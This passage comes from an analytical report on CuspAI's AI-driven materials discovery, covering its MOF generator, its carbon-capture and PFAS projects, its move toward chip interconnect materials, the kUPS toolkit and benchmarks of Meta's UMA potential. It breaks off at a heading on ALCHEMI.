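The potentials did well in an easier comparison with experiments. For three familiar MOFs, the researchers computed how much carbon dioxide each takes up at very low pressure. The best potential, a version of Meta's UMA, was off by a factor of about 1.8 on average, roughly as much as laboratories differ when they measure the same MOF. But these three MOFs hold carbon dioxide by weak attraction, and a MOF for outdoor air may need stronger, reactive binding. When Sriram and colleagues added amines to MOFs in their calculations, the binding of water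 generally strengthened about as much as that of carbon dioxide. They caution that they did not always place the gas close to the amines.

### CuspAI's generator

CuspAI's main contribution was a set of invented MOFs. According to the methods section, the model that generated them, at least in 2025, was an autoregressive transformer, not a variational autoencoder or a diffusion model. This type of network, also used in chatbots, builds a sequence one item at a time and chooses each item based on the earlier ones. Here the items were parts of a MOF: the pattern of connections, the metal clusters and the links. Separate software then assembled the parts into a three-dimensional structure.

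Choosing from a catalogue of parts avoids many, but not all, of the impossible arrangements that a program can produce when it places atoms freely. The generator proposed 53,000 structures. The team relaxed them with a classical force field, simulated them at room temperature, and rejected any whose unit cell exploded or collapsed. It also rejected structures that had overlapping atoms, wrongly bonded metals, more than 250 atoms in the unit cell, or pores that were too narrow or too wide. About 4,000 structures, or 7.5%, passed.

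From these, the team picked the 460 that added the most variety to the dataset and relaxed them with DFT. They tended to have larger pores and lower densities than MOFs already made. All 460 are computed candidates chosen for training. The team considered how strongly each one held carbon dioxide, but only as one of several features for picking varied structures, not to find the best performers.

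### The carbon-capture materials that chemists made

CuspAI and Meta also searched for a MOF to use. Edwards described the outcome to Bloomberg in July 2026, in an article The Star carried as *British AI startup targets new materials*. CuspAI built a library of 300 trillion possible MOFs, and its system narrowed these to 10. Chemists managed to make only some of the 10, and none outperformed materials already on sale.

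This negative result is the clearest laboratory result CuspAI has disclosed. Edwards did not say how many of the ten the chemists made, so nobody can compare the success rate with the A-Lab's 63% or MatterGen's one in four. He also did not name the commercial materials or the measure on which they were better. The measure matters because a new MOF could hold plenty of gas and still be a worse choice than a cheaper material. *An Open Data Approach for Comparing CO2 Sorbents* (Burunova, Vetik and colleagues, 2026) compares seven classes of carbon dioxide sorbent and finds that their performance overlaps substantially. It also notes growing attention to speed, lifetime, cost and the energy needed to release the gas, as well as capacity.

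Seven months earlier, CuspAI had given a much more positive account of SkyVault, a carbon-capture project. In *A Year at the Cusp: 2025*, published that December, Edwards and Welling wrote that materials had gone from generative design through synthesis and "experimental validation" in six months. The review includes no measurements or comparison with existing products.

SkyVault may be the project that Edwards described to Bloomberg. Both were early searches for carbon-capture materials, and in both, chemists made and tested some of the proposed materials. But the Bloomberg article doesn't use the name SkyVault, and CuspAI's review describes the work with Meta separately, without connecting it to SkyVault.

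If the projects are the same, "experimental validation" in December referred to materials that Edwards later said were not state of the art. The phrase would still be accurate, since chemists had made and measured the materials, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the materials worked well. If the projects are separate, SkyVault's performance remains undisclosed.

### The Kemira project

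Kemira sells water treatment chemicals and had revenue of €2.8 billion in 2025. The leading way to remove PFAS from water is granular activated carbon, a porous material that traps a wide range of substances. Kemira already has a business regenerating used carbon, and it asked CuspAI whether AI could design a material that is more selective and lasts longer.

The partners announced their results on 21 May 2026 in Kemira's *New AI-Designed Materials Show Promising Potential to Remove "Forever Chemicals"* (2026). Under the brief, the materials had to remove particular PFAS at concentrations below one part per billion and be stable in water, environmentally compatible, possible to synthesise and cost-effective. A material that works well at half a part per billion could meet the concentration requirement and still leave far more PFAS in the water than a limit of a few parts per trillion allows.

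Kemira named three target molecules:

- PFOS has a chain of eight carbon atoms and was widely used in stain repellents and firefighting foam.
- PFBS is a relative with a four-carbon chain, which manufacturers adopted as a replacement.
- GenX is the trade name of a compound that replaced PFOA in making fluorinated plastics.

Shorter chains generally cling less well to activated carbon, so PFBS is a useful test of whether a designed material can do better.

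Kemira said that in six months the project explored about 300 trillion possible MOFs and produced more than 5,000 new designs with property data for all three molecules. The partners narrowed these to about 20. They also reported new functional groups (chemical attachments that help a pore bind its target) that might be useful in other adsorbents.

The two companies have described the 20 differently. In May, Kemira called them "selected priority candidates now advancing to further development", with "further development and testing" as the next phase. In July, CuspAI's launch release, as carried by North American Clean Energy, called them "validated". Kemira's fuller account suggests that this may not mean physically tested. It describes a discovery phase that delivered "designs" with "property data", and doesn't mention synthesis, samples or measurements in water. Sampo Lahtinen, Kemira's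 head of research and innovation, said the teams had evaluated every candidate against industrial requirements, which they could have done by calculation and expert review. The phrase "further development and testing" could imply that some testing had already taken place, but Kemira reported none. On this evidence, the 20 were computed candidates in May 2026.

The claim that the project compressed discovery "from years to six months" also calls for caution. The six months are not directly comparable with the 2.6 years that experts in Scott and colleagues' study gave for the design stage, because NIST counts bench-scale trials as part of that stage and Kemira reported none.

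The carbon-capture project is a reason for caution about the PFAS candidates. It also began with 300 trillion possible MOFs and ended with a short list, but the shortlisted materials were no better than existing ones. The PFAS candidates may do better, because activated carbon is not selective and leaves more room for improvement. But they have to work in water, where a MOF can slowly break down and dissolved substances compete for its pores. According to eWeek, the PFAS project also has not shown long-term durability or regulatory readiness.

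### What it means to explore 300 trillion structures

CuspAI can't have simulated 300 trillion MOFs. The Kemira project took six months, and simulating that many would take about nine and a half years even at a million structures a second, which is far faster than any realistic simulation. The 5,000 designs with property data are about one in every 60 billion of the 300 trillion.

The figure makes more sense as a count of combinations. If each MOF has three positions for links, a hypothetical catalogue of 2,300 parts (1,000 patterns of connection, 300 metal clusters and 1,000 links) allows 1,000 × 300 × 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 combinations, or 300 trillion. CuspAI has not published the real numbers, but its 2025 generator combined parts in this way. The same total appears in both projects, which also suggests that they used the same library or a very similar one.

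A program can rule out much of such a space without evaluating individual structures. In the illustration, excluding one metal cluster because water destroys it removes a trillion MOFs at once. A generator can also learn which combinations tend to score well and propose similar ones, so it explores only a tiny part of the space, ideally one with good candidates.

"Explored" therefore reasonably describes what CuspAI did. The launch release's claim that CuspAI was able to "screen" the space is harder to defend, since screening normally means checking every member. Kemira also wrote that the project had evaluated a record number of structures, but did not give the number. The size of the space also doesn't show that the final 20 are the best MOFs in it. A search that skips nearly everything depends on rough early estimates, and an unusual structure that scores too low at that stage will never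 reach the careful calculations.

### Whether each test improves the next search

David Fairen-Jimenez, a professor of molecular engineering at the University of Cambridge, told Bloomberg that machine learning has "certainly" sped up the development of new materials. But he said that designing a material that radically improves on existing ones is slow and expensive, and that AI can give only limited help. He called the technology "super useful" but rejected the idea of "some magic coming from machine learning alone". Fairen-Jimenez has founded two materials companies and does not advise CuspAI.

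CuspAI's case rests on a cycle between computing and experiment, not on machine learning alone. In their December review, Edwards and Welling wrote that the system selects experiments by how much each should reduce its uncertainty, then uses the results to recalibrate its models and its later choices. On this view, even a failed material should improve the next shortlist. If a MOF falls apart in damp air, for example, the system can rank others with the same weak joint lower. Edwards and Welling presented SkyVault as a demonstration, and considered the system's ability to improve with experience more important than the six-month timeline.

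The principle is sound. Google DeepMind's GNoME applied it on a large scale, and its success rate rose steeply from round to round. But GNoME learned from DFT calculations, which a computer can run by the thousand, while CuspAI's carbon-capture project produced fewer than ten materials. That is very little to learn from, especially if several properties fell short at once. CuspAI's review doesn't give success rates for successive rounds of synthesis, which would be direct evidence of whether its searches are improving.

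Some of the knowledge gained from carbon capture should also help with removing PFAS. Knowing which metal clusters and links chemists can assemble is useful for any MOF. Measurements of how strongly a pore holds carbon dioxide would help much less, because PFAS molecules are larger and surrounded by water.

People may also have to work out why a prediction failed before software can learn from it. The University of Chicago describes a case involving COF-999, a carbon-capture material from a related, metal-free family. Experimental results didn't match the computed behaviour, and theorists and experimentalists working together came to suspect that water was still trapped in a sample the experimentalists had believed was dry. This led them to a rule for making the material so that its pores don't retain water. An automated system that assumed the sample was dry could have marked down a good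 structure.

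## 2025 to 2026: the turn to materials for chipmaking

When CuspAI launched in June 2024, Edwards suggested energy storage, catalysis and purification as further uses for its porous materials, but did not mention chips. Two years later, in the Bloomberg interview carried by The Star, he said the company had changed direction over the previous year because of intense demand from the chip supply chain. He said chipmakers and their suppliers were "frantically searching for new materials" and that CuspAI had been "literally pulled by all four limbs".

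The change began earlier than that account suggests. In March 2025, CuspAI named semiconductors as one of its first focus areas, alongside carbon capture and energy storage. In September it mentioned semiconductor partnerships it had not yet announced, while Edwards told Fortune (2025) only that the company was looking at partnerships in the industry. Martin van den Brink became an adviser the same month. He is a former technology chief of ASML, which makes the machines that print patterns onto chips. By December CuspAI said it had "significantly expanded" its semiconductor work, and listed logic, memory, wiring, packaging, power delivery and cooling as areas where progress depends on materials.

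CuspAI continued to work on materials for other industries. Hyundai Motor Group invested in the company in September 2025, and in November the two announced a partnership on more efficient, durable and stable materials for future vehicles. Fortune reported that the work could involve batteries or hydrogen fuel cells. CuspAI also began working with Topsoe, a Danish catalyst maker, and the Technical University of Denmark on more efficient catalysts. CuspAI's 2025 review gives no results for either project.

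### The memory shortage

The demand Edwards described coincided with a severe shortage of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, published in November 2026, the research firm Counterpoint put third-quarter DRAM revenue at just under $200 billion, up 369% in a year. Shipments rose only about 4%, so the average price was roughly four and a half times its level a year earlier. The price of one common memory chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

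The steepest rise came early in the year. TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) forecast that contract prices would rise by 90 to 95% in the first quarter. By July, the month of CuspAI's announcement, TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast a further rise of 13 to 18% in the third quarter. Han's *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (2026) reported in late October that industry sources expected the leading makers to supply 30 to 50% less over the next two to three quarters.

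A new material is unlikely to end this shortage. Scott and colleagues' experts gave a figure of 12.5 years for electronics, so a material begun in 2026 would arrive in the late 2030s. But the shortage gives chipmakers money and a reason to spend it. Samsung alone made a record operating profit of about $80 billion in the third quarter, and at these prices any change that lets a factory produce more working memory is worth a great deal.

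### Why thin wires resist

The wiring inside a chip, which engineers call interconnect, shows what the industry wants from new materials. A wire's resistance is

R = ρL / A

where L is its length, A is the area of its cross-section and ρ is the resistivity of the metal. Halving both the width and the height of a wire cuts A to a quarter, so every micrometre of it resists four times as much. Higher resistance slows signals and wastes power as heat.

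ρ also rises in very thin wires. In a large piece of copper, an electron travels about 40 nanometres on average before something deflects it, usually the vibration of the atoms. This distance is the mean free path, λ. In a wire 10 nanometres wide, many electrons hit the wire's surface or a boundary between two of the metal's small crystals (grains) before they travel that far. Thinner wires also tend to have smaller grains, and so more boundaries.

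A rough formula for a wire or film of thickness d is

ρ(d) ≈ ρ₀ + c × ρ₀λ / d

Here ρ₀ is the metal's bulk resistivity, and c depends on how strongly the walls and grain boundaries scatter electrons. When d is large, the second term is small, so the metal with the lowest ρ₀ conducts best. As d shrinks, the second term becomes the larger one, and the product ρ₀λ is a better guide to which metal will conduct best.

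The table's values of ρ₀ and λ come from *Thickness dependence of the resistivity of platinum-group metal thin films* (Dutta, Sankaran and colleagues, 2017). The last three columns show results from the rough formula with c set to 1 for every metal, for illustration only.

| Metal | ρ₀ (microhm-cm) | λ (nm) | ρ₀λ (10⁻¹⁶ ohm-m²) | Estimated ρ at 30 nm | At 5 nm | At 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
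| Copper | 1.71 | 40.6 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 15.6 | 24.9 |
| Ruthenium | 7.6 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 9.3 | 17.6 | 24.3 |
| Iridium | 5.2 | 8.1 | 4.2 | 6.6 | 13.6 | 19.2 |

In bulk, copper conducts more than four times as well as ruthenium. In this estimate, the two conduct equally well at 3 nanometres, and iridium conducts better than both.

Dutta and colleagues, working mainly at the Belgian chip research centre imec, found much the same in real films. They deposited metals in layers 3 to 30 nanometres thick, heated them to 420°C for 20 minutes and measured their resistance. Copper had much lower resistance than ruthenium and iridium at 10 nanometres and above, but at about 5 nanometres and below their resistance was as low as copper's or lower.

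The real value of c differs between metals. Grain boundaries in the ruthenium and iridium films reflected roughly twice the share of electrons that those in copper did, which raises the films' resistivity. To check that the mean free path was still the main cause, the researchers gave copper the mean free path of ruthenium in their model, keeping ρ₀λ and everything else the same. The resulting curve came close to their measured curve for ruthenium.

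Copper atoms also drift into the surrounding insulator, so manufacturers line each trench with a barrier layer and another layer that helps the copper stick. These layers conduct poorly and are hard to make thinner. If they took up 2 nanometres on each side, they would fill a fifth of the width of a 20-nanometre wire and two-fifths of a 10-nanometre one. Ruthenium and iridium may not need these layers. Their atoms also bond more strongly than copper's, which helps them withstand electromigration, in which the current gradually pushes atoms along the wire until a gap opens.

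These advantages matter most for ruthenium, because its lead over copper on ρ₀λ is modest and some other calculations put the two about level.

### How scarce the two metals are

Mines produce more than 20 million tonnes of copper a year, but only about 30 tonnes of ruthenium and 7 or 8 tonnes of iridium. South Africa supplies most of both, and Zimbabwe and Russia most of the rest. Both metals are by-products, chiefly of platinum mining, so a higher price for iridium does little to increase output.

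Chips contain very little of these metals. A layer of ruthenium 20 nanometres thick, covering a 300-millimetre silicon wafer, weighs about 18 milligrams. Ten million wafers with three such layers each would hold about half a tonne, or 2% of a year's ruthenium output. The same layers in iridium, which is denser, would weigh almost a tonne, about an eighth of a year's iridium output. Factories would have to buy more than this, because some of the metal never ends up on the wafer.

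Chipmakers that use ruthenium are exposed to sudden price jumps and to a strike, power failure or export ban in one of the very few countries that produce it, though on these numbers they are not about to use up the world's supply. Iridium carries the same risks, and adopting it widely would also strain its supply. A substitute would therefore be worth having even if it conducted no better. Edwards told Bloomberg that one of CuspAI's goals is to reduce or eliminate the use of both metals in chipmaking.

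### What a substitute must also do

Low resistance is only one of the requirements.

- **Deposition:** the material has to fill trenches around ten nanometres wide without leaving gaps. If it is a compound, it also has to keep the right proportions of each element all the way down.
- **Adhesion:** it must stick to the insulator. Even ruthenium bonds poorly to some insulators, and Dutta and colleagues had to put about 2 nanometres of titanium under their platinum films. A layer like that uses up space, just as copper's barrier does.
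- **Heat:** later manufacturing steps can reach about 400°C, and the wire must not react with its surroundings or change its structure.
- **Contamination:** stray atoms must not reach the transistors. Factories are also wary of toxic or radioactive elements, and of any element new to a production line, because traces of it can spread between machines.
- **Existing equipment:** the tools that deposit, etch and polish metals must be able to handle it, or somebody has to develop new ones.

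CuspAI's earlier searches did not face most of these constraints. A MOF traps molecules in its pores, so simulating a small block of the crystal can account for much of its performance, and a chemist can test it as a powder. A wire's performance depends heavily on its walls, its grain boundaries and the materials next to it, which a computed crystal structure does not include.

The computing also differs. Machine-learned potentials such as Meta's UMA do not predict how well electrons move through a structure, so researchers generally still need DFT for that. But the crystals are simpler, and many candidate conductors have fewer than 20 atoms in the unit cell, which is within MatterGen's range.

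The kind of disorder that complicated the A-Lab and MatterGen results is a bigger problem for a conductor, because it could raise resistivity enough to make a wire unusable. *CuxAl1-x films as Alternatives to Copper for Advanced Interconnect Metallization* (2024), a study of copper-aluminium mixtures, notes that among metallic compounds only those with an ordered arrangement of atoms have low bulk resistivity.

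### Recent searches for new conductors

Most published searches start from databases of known or predicted crystals. Maeng, Lim and colleagues began with 2,106 ruthenium compounds in *First-principles high-throughput screening of ruthenium compounds for advanced interconnects* (2026). They kept the 805 that were metallic, were stable or nearly stable, and had at most 20 atoms in the smallest repeating cell. They then computed ρ₀λ with DFT and used the energy that binds the atoms together as a proxy for reliability.

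The researchers let a compound pass even if it was up to 20% worse than copper on either measure, to avoid ruling out a material that might be easier to manufacture. Sixty-one compounds passed, and other laboratories had already made 14 of them.

A search like this does little to avoid scarce elements unless scarcity is one of its criteria. Of the list's 23 two-element candidates, nine combine ruthenium with iridium, osmium, rhodium or rhenium, which are also rare, and another four contain radioactive technetium or uranium. The most practical may be AlRu, an alloy-like compound of aluminium and ruthenium that has already done well in experiments. Its ρ₀λ is better than copper's (5.6 against 6.7 in this calculation), and an AlRu wire would contain roughly half as much ruthenium as a wire of pure ruthenium.

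*Cobalt Binary Compounds for Advanced Interconnect Materials* (Maeng, 2026) describes a similar search of 143 cobalt compounds. The search found 13 candidates, six of which beat copper on both measures.

The calculations behind such rankings use a shortcut, assuming that every electron in a metal has the same mean free path. In *Validation of constant mean free path and relaxation time approximations*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the shortcut with full calculations of how atomic vibrations scatter electrons in seven metals, including copper and ruthenium but not iridium. They judged it good enough for a first screening. But the typical error was 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ ohm-m², about as large as the 20% margin that Maeng and colleagues allowed, so the shortcut can separate promising metals from hopeless ones but can't reliably rank those near the cut-off.

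Designers need more than an accurate ρ₀λ to choose a metal. *Exploring binary intermetallics for advanced interconnect applications using ab initio simulations* (2025) points out that metals with a short mean free path tend to have high bulk resistivity, so designers have to balance the two. The best material for a chip's thinnest wires may therefore be a poor one for the thicker wires above them.

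In *Accelerated Discovery of Topological Conductors for Nanoscale Interconnects*, Tyner, Rogers and colleagues (2025), including researchers at IBM, looked instead for topological conductors. In these materials, the pattern of electron energies gives the surface its own conducting paths. Disorder does not easily block these paths, and they carry a growing share of the current as a wire gets thinner. The researchers simulated progressively thinner wires and extrapolated to zero thickness, which isolated the surface's contribution.

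Titanium sulphide, zirconium diboride and the nitrides of molybdenum, tantalum and tungsten performed best, conducting as well as copper or better. None of them contains a platinum-group metal. Calculations also indicated that the titanium and zirconium compounds would not react with silicon dioxide, a stand-in for the insulator.

Both materials would have failed Maeng and colleagues' rules, which set a cut-off for ρ₀λ of about 8. Zirconium diboride has a value of 11 to 12, and titanium sulphide 37 to 41. Which test is right depends on whether the surface paths work in a real wire at room temperature, and Tyner and colleagues simulated them at absolute zero. Earlier experiments on zirconium diboride were somewhat encouraging, as they had found low resistivity in thin films. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had made titanium sulphide in this form.

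### What CuspAI has published on semiconductors

CuspAI has described its ambitions for chips but not its results. In December 2025 Edwards and Welling promised to share more of their semiconductor work during 2026, but the company's posts up to the end of May and its website in August named no semiconductor candidate, sample or measurement. CuspAI has disclosed more about its work on PFAS.

CuspAI has not said that it is looking for a new wiring material. Its December review lists wiring among several areas where materials matter, and Edwards did not tell Bloomberg which uses of ruthenium and iridium he hopes to replace. LaPedus's *CuspAI, Others Form Materials Discovery Foundry* names chip equipment makers among the Foundry's founding members. So far, these companies have described what they hope to achieve with CuspAI, not anything it has delivered.

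Commercial secrecy could explain much of this. Geetika Gupta, a senior director at Nvidia, told Bloomberg that companies treat a lot of this information "as a secret sauce". Secrecy could also hold back the software. Edwards and Welling argue that CuspAI gains an advantage by learning which materials suit real manufacturing processes and using that knowledge in later projects. But a chipmaker that has paid to find a better metal has good reason to stop its rivals from benefiting.

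## April to July 2026: how the software runs a search

CuspAI runs its searches with MIRA, a proprietary software agent that plans the work and calls other programs to carry it out. The fullest public description of MIRA is a few sentences in the July 2026 launch release carried by North American Clean Energy. No technical report or benchmark of MIRA appears to be public. CuspAI's code page lists two major open-source releases and four smaller tools, but not MIRA. One of the major releases is kUPS, the molecular simulation toolkit that CuspAI published on 23 April 2026. Outsiders can therefore examine much of the simulation step in detail, but not the steps before and after it.

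### From a request to a set of proposals

Suppose a customer wants a porous material that captures carbon dioxide from damp air at 25°C and releases it at 60°C. (This example is invented, because CuspAI has not published a request to MIRA.) Someone has to turn this request into numbers, such as the humidity, the minimum capacity, the number of cycles the material must survive and the maximum cost. If they set a capacity but no lifetime, the search may return a material that falls apart in a month.

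Some requests also need more than the simulation tools CuspAI has named, including two examples from the release, a semiconductor with a target band gap and a low-cost polymer. Meta's UMA predicts energies and forces, which don't give a band gap, although SiliconANGLE's *AI materials science startup CuspAI raises $450M in funding* (2026) describes it as mapping the electronic properties of compounds. MIRA would need another model or a DFT calculation for the semiconductor, and price data for the polymer, none of which the release names.

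CuspAI calls MIRA an "autonomous scientific agent". Such agents usually rely on a language model to plan their steps, although CuspAI has not said how MIRA plans its own. Language models sometimes invent facts, and an invented melting point could misdirect a search. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory that is building its own research assistant, acknowledges this problem and gives a high-quality database of materials properties as its first safeguard. CuspAI's licensed crystal data could serve the same purpose.

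CuspAI's agents then find candidates for MIRA. According to Coyne, they search a proprietary database and also generate structures that have never existed. Known materials are worth searching because they usually come with a recipe. The generator can fail by proposing an impossible structure or merely a known crystal with one element swapped for another. Aron Walsh, CuspAI's chief scientific officer, supervised an academic study of the novelty of generated crystals, *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials* (2026). CuspAI has not said what share of MIRA's proposals are valid or new. In the company's 2025 work with Meta, 7.5% of the generated MOFs passed the first checks.

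The next step is property prediction, which MIRA can do for "millions of candidates", according to the release. CuspAI has named three tools for this step: kUPS runs the simulations, UMA supplies the forces between atoms, and Nvidia's ALCHEMI speeds up the calculations.

### kUPS

Researchers normally use one program to relax a structure, another to follow its atoms as they move and a third for Monte Carlo simulations of gas uptake. Each has its own file formats, so they also write code to connect them. CuspAI designed kUPS so that every operation has the same form:

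new state = operation(state, random key)

The state is a complete record of the simulation at one moment, including the positions of the atoms, the unit cell and the temperature. The random key is a number that fixes every random choice in the operation. For example, in a Monte Carlo step that tries to insert a carbon dioxide molecule, the key determines the molecule's position, its orientation and the random draw that decides whether the program accepts the insertion. The operation returns either a state with one more molecule or the old state.

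Since nothing else affects the result, replaying the same keys from the same starting state gives a bit-for-bit identical run. This is safest to assume on the same hardware and software, because different chips can round numbers differently. A researcher can also stop a run, save the state and carry on later. Being able to repeat a run exactly makes mistakes in the code much easier to find, but it doesn't improve accuracy, since a simulation with a poor force field will give the same wrong answer every time.

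The common form also lets researchers chain operations. Calculating the forces and then moving the atoms gives a simulation at constant energy. Adding a thermostat holds the temperature constant, and adding a barostat holds the pressure constant too. CuspAI estimates that writing a new kind of simulation could take an afternoon instead of weeks, but has not published a test of this. A companion tool, Tojax, converts neural networks written in PyTorch, the most common software for building them, to run inside kUPS.

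kUPS can also simulate many materials at once. A graphics chip (GPU) has thousands of small processors, and a single MOF with 114 atoms leaves most of them idle. For 1,000 such MOFs, kUPS would put all 114,000 atoms in one table, with a column recording which MOF each atom belongs to. A second table would hold the 1,000 unit cells and temperatures. The GPU can then perform each operation on the whole batch. Gao, Köhler and colleagues (2026), in *kUPS*, say that a batch can contain thousands of simulations. They released the toolkit under the Apache licence, which allows commercial use.

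### The two speed tests

CuspAI published two benchmarks, both using an Nvidia L4, one of the smaller GPUs for data centres.

In the comparison with ASE, the standard Python software for this work, kUPS simulated the motion of a single 114-atom MOF at constant temperature, using forces from MACE, another machine-learned potential. kUPS had 1.8 times the throughput of ASE, and CuspAI attributes the whole gain to less overhead in the loop around the neural network. Batching several MOFs would probably increase the lead, while using a larger MOF would probably reduce it because the network would take up more of the time. For example, removing 8 milliseconds of overhead per step makes the simulation 1.8 times as fast if the network needs 10 milliseconds, but only 1.08 times as fast if it needs 100.

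kUPS on the L4 had 49 times the throughput of RASPA, a widely used program for gas adsorption, on a single CPU core. CuspAI compared the two by simulating carbon dioxide uptake with grand-canonical Monte Carlo in the same MOF, repeated three times in each direction to make a block of 3,078 atoms. The block held about 30 gas molecules on average.

That test shows that this type of simulation can run well on a GPU, which is useful because Monte Carlo normally makes one small change at a time and is hard to run in parallel. But the test compares a whole GPU with a small part of a server. Many servers have 64 cores or more, and a company with many MOFs to screen can give each core a different MOF. If the cores did not slow each other down, 49 would match the L4, and 64 would beat it by about 30%. A fairer comparison would give the cost or the electricity used per MOF.

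CuspAI also does not say which version of RASPA it used, although Ran and colleagues rewrote the program with speed in mind for RASPA3. It does not report whether the two programs predicted the same uptake, and it does not compare kUPS with other GPU programs for adsorption, at least one of which already existed.

The force field matters even more. CuspAI's *Packaged Simulations*, part of the kUPS documentation, shows that the ready-made adsorption program uses a classical force field and rigid gas molecules. The ready-made programs for relaxing structures and simulating their motion can use UMA. The 49-fold figure therefore almost certainly describes classical simulations, and customers can't use it to judge how quickly kUPS would calculate gas uptake with UMA.

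### How UMA works

Meta's researchers built UMA on eSEN, an earlier equivariant network. Each atom starts with a list of numbers that depends on its element. In every layer, the network updates each atom's list using information from atoms less than 0.6 nanometres away. After the last layer, it converts the lists into an energy.

In the small and medium versions, the force on an atom is the slope of that energy:

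F = −dE/dx

If moving an atom 0.01 nanometres to the right lowers the energy by 0.02 electronvolts, the force is 2 electronvolts per nanometre to the right. Deriving forces from changes in energy stops a simulated material from gaining or losing energy for no physical reason. The large version, which Meta's researchers describe as a proof of principle, predicts forces directly and so lacks this protection.

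UMA was trained on five datasets, which together contain more than 30 billion atoms. They cover inorganic materials, individual molecules, crystals made of molecules, molecules on catalyst surfaces, and gases in MOFs. The MOF data come from the 2025 dataset that CuspAI helped to make, and had a quarter of the weight of the inorganic materials data in training. The datasets use different DFT settings, which can give different energies for the same atoms, so the user has to choose which dataset's settings UMA's predictions should match.

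A network that covers this much chemistry needs many parameters, but long simulations need a fast one. Meta's solution, which *UMA* calls a mixture of linear experts, is to store several sets of weights and blend them:

y = α₁W₁x + α₂W₂x + … = W\*x, where W\* = α₁W₁ + α₂W₂ + …

Here x is the input to part of a layer, y is the output, each W is one expert's weights, and each α is that expert's share in the blend, with the shares adding up to 1. With two experts whose weights are 2 and 6 and whose shares are three-quarters and one-quarter, the blended weight W\* is 3. The shares depend on the elements present, the electric charge, the electron spin and the DFT settings, but not on where the atoms are. A program can therefore compute W\* once, before a simulation starts, and then use a single small network for every step.

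This saves the most time in a long simulation of one material. A batch of different MOFs needs a different blend for each composition. Inserting a gas molecule also changes the composition, which is inconvenient for Monte Carlo simulations.

The speeds in the table are for 1,000 atoms on one Nvidia H100. The last column gives the average error on the hardest test of adsorption energies in MOFs.

| Version of UMA | Parameters in total | Parameters in use | Steps per second | MOF error (eV) |
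|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small 1.1 | 150 million | 6 million | 16 | 0.290 |
| Small 1.2 | 290 million | 6 million | 24 | 0.303 |
| Medium 1.1 | 1.4 billion | 50 million | 3 | 0.294 |
| Large | 700 million | 700 million | 1.6 | n/a |

(Newer code accounts for some of the speed of Small 1.2, and Small 1.1 runs about as fast with it.)

Meta's researchers give a rough accuracy target for each type of material. On a standard test of inorganic crystals, UMA's average energy error is 0.017 to 0.020 electronvolts per atom, about the upper end of the 0.01 to 0.02 target range. Its errors for molecules on catalysts are well within the target. For MOFs the target is 0.1 electronvolts, and all three versions tested have errors about three times that large. At room temperature, an error of 0.3 electronvolts changes the exponential term in the Monte Carlo rule more than 100,000-fold. UMA may be more accurate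 for MOFs than these results suggest, because the test's reference energies apparently come from the 2023 dataset, with its empty-framework error.

The distance limit is another weakness. In UMA, a molecule more than 0.6 nanometres from every other atom does not interact with anything. Some MOF pores are wide enough for this to happen, and real electric forces reach further. Meta's researchers also warn that UMA may not handle charges and spins that were absent from its training data. Both problems make PFAS harder to model than carbon dioxide, since PFOS, one of the PFAS, carries a negative charge in water. UMA's MOF data also contain no PFAS.

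### Outside tests

*MOFSimBench* (Kraß, Huang and Moosavi, 2025) compared more than 20 universal potentials with DFT, using a main set of 100 porous structures, 83 of them MOFs. Its main comparison did not include UMA, but the version of eSEN it tested was among the best. After relaxation with eSEN, 89% of structures had a volume within 10% of the DFT result, compared with 62% for a classical force field adapted to MOFs. eSEN was also more accurate than classical methods at predicting how strongly 26 MOFs attract carbon dioxide and water.

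eSEN was weaker on stiffness, with an average error of 22%. Some structures also failed under one potential and not under another, which suggests that each network has its own gaps. Running a second potential on the shortlist would be a cheap way to catch some of these failures. The two potentials in the main comparison that predicted forces directly, as UMA's large version does, did badly. With one of them, 96% of the relaxations had not finished after 5,000 steps.

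UMA's medium version got the highest score to date on Matbench Discovery, a popular test of whether a potential can identify stable crystals. Kraß and colleagues found almost no correlation between the test's scores for finding stable crystals and performance on MOFs, so UMA's top score is weak evidence of how well it works in CuspAI's carbon-capture and PFAS searches.

Two studies from 2026 compared UMA with laboratory measurements, and they seem to disagree. Jaffrelot Inizan, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *uMOF*, trained new potentials on a much smaller set of more accurate DFT calculations. Across 13 MOFs, their potentials predicted the heat released when carbon dioxide binds with an average error of 4 kilojoules per mole. They report that this is more than 80% below the error of a version of UMA, which implies an error of over 20 for UMA. But they took the UMA results from another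 group's paper, and they were testing their own product. (Kristin Persson, one of the team, also advises CuspAI.)

Bui, Rotskoff and Markland (2026), in *Characterizing adsorption thermodynamics in carbon capture materials*, found UMA's medium version slightly more accurate than the best uMOF potential. They compared the carbon dioxide uptake predicted by eight potentials with measurements on 20 well-known MOFs. UMA-medium was off by a factor of about 1.5 on average and the best uMOF potential by about 1.7, but the uMOF potential needed only a tenth of the computation. This is the better evidence on UMA, because the researchers had built neither potential and ran both in the same way. The two studies measured different things and may have used different versions of UMA, so both results could be correct.

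Of the machine-learned potentials the Stanford researchers tested, only UMA-medium and the uMOF potential came close to the measurements; UMA Small 1.1 did not. They did not test UMA Small 1.2, the version used as an example in the kUPS documentation. CuspAI has not said which version MIRA uses.

Bui and colleagues also show why the force field matters for carbon capture. A standard classical force field was off by a factor of only 1.9 on average, mainly because most of the 20 MOFs hold carbon dioxide weakly. For those that hold it strongly, the force field underestimated uptake by factors of five to seven. Fast classical simulations are therefore least reliable for the strongly binding materials that are generally needed to capture carbon dioxide from air.

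The method uses UMA-medium to map the energy of one carbon dioxide molecule throughout a MOF's pores, which takes up to two hours per MOF on an H100. A second neural network then uses the map to calculate the uptake at every pressure in seconds, without Monte Carlo. At two hours each, mapping a million MOFs would take about 230 years on one chip, or 12 weeks on 1,000 chips. If MIRA predicts gas uptake for millions of candidates, it must use a much faster method for most of them.

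Evidence on less familiar chemistry is mixed. *Benchmarking universal machine learning interatomic potentials for supported nanoparticles* (2026) found that, without further training, universal potentials can be very useful for simulating metal particles on a surface, but are too slow for many large simulations. Some researchers already use specialised versions. *Neutron Spectroscopy Transformed* (2026), a study of nitrogen moving through the MOF ZIF-8, compared fine-tuned versions of UMA with a uMOF potential and used the latter for most of its simulations.

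### What ALCHEMI adds

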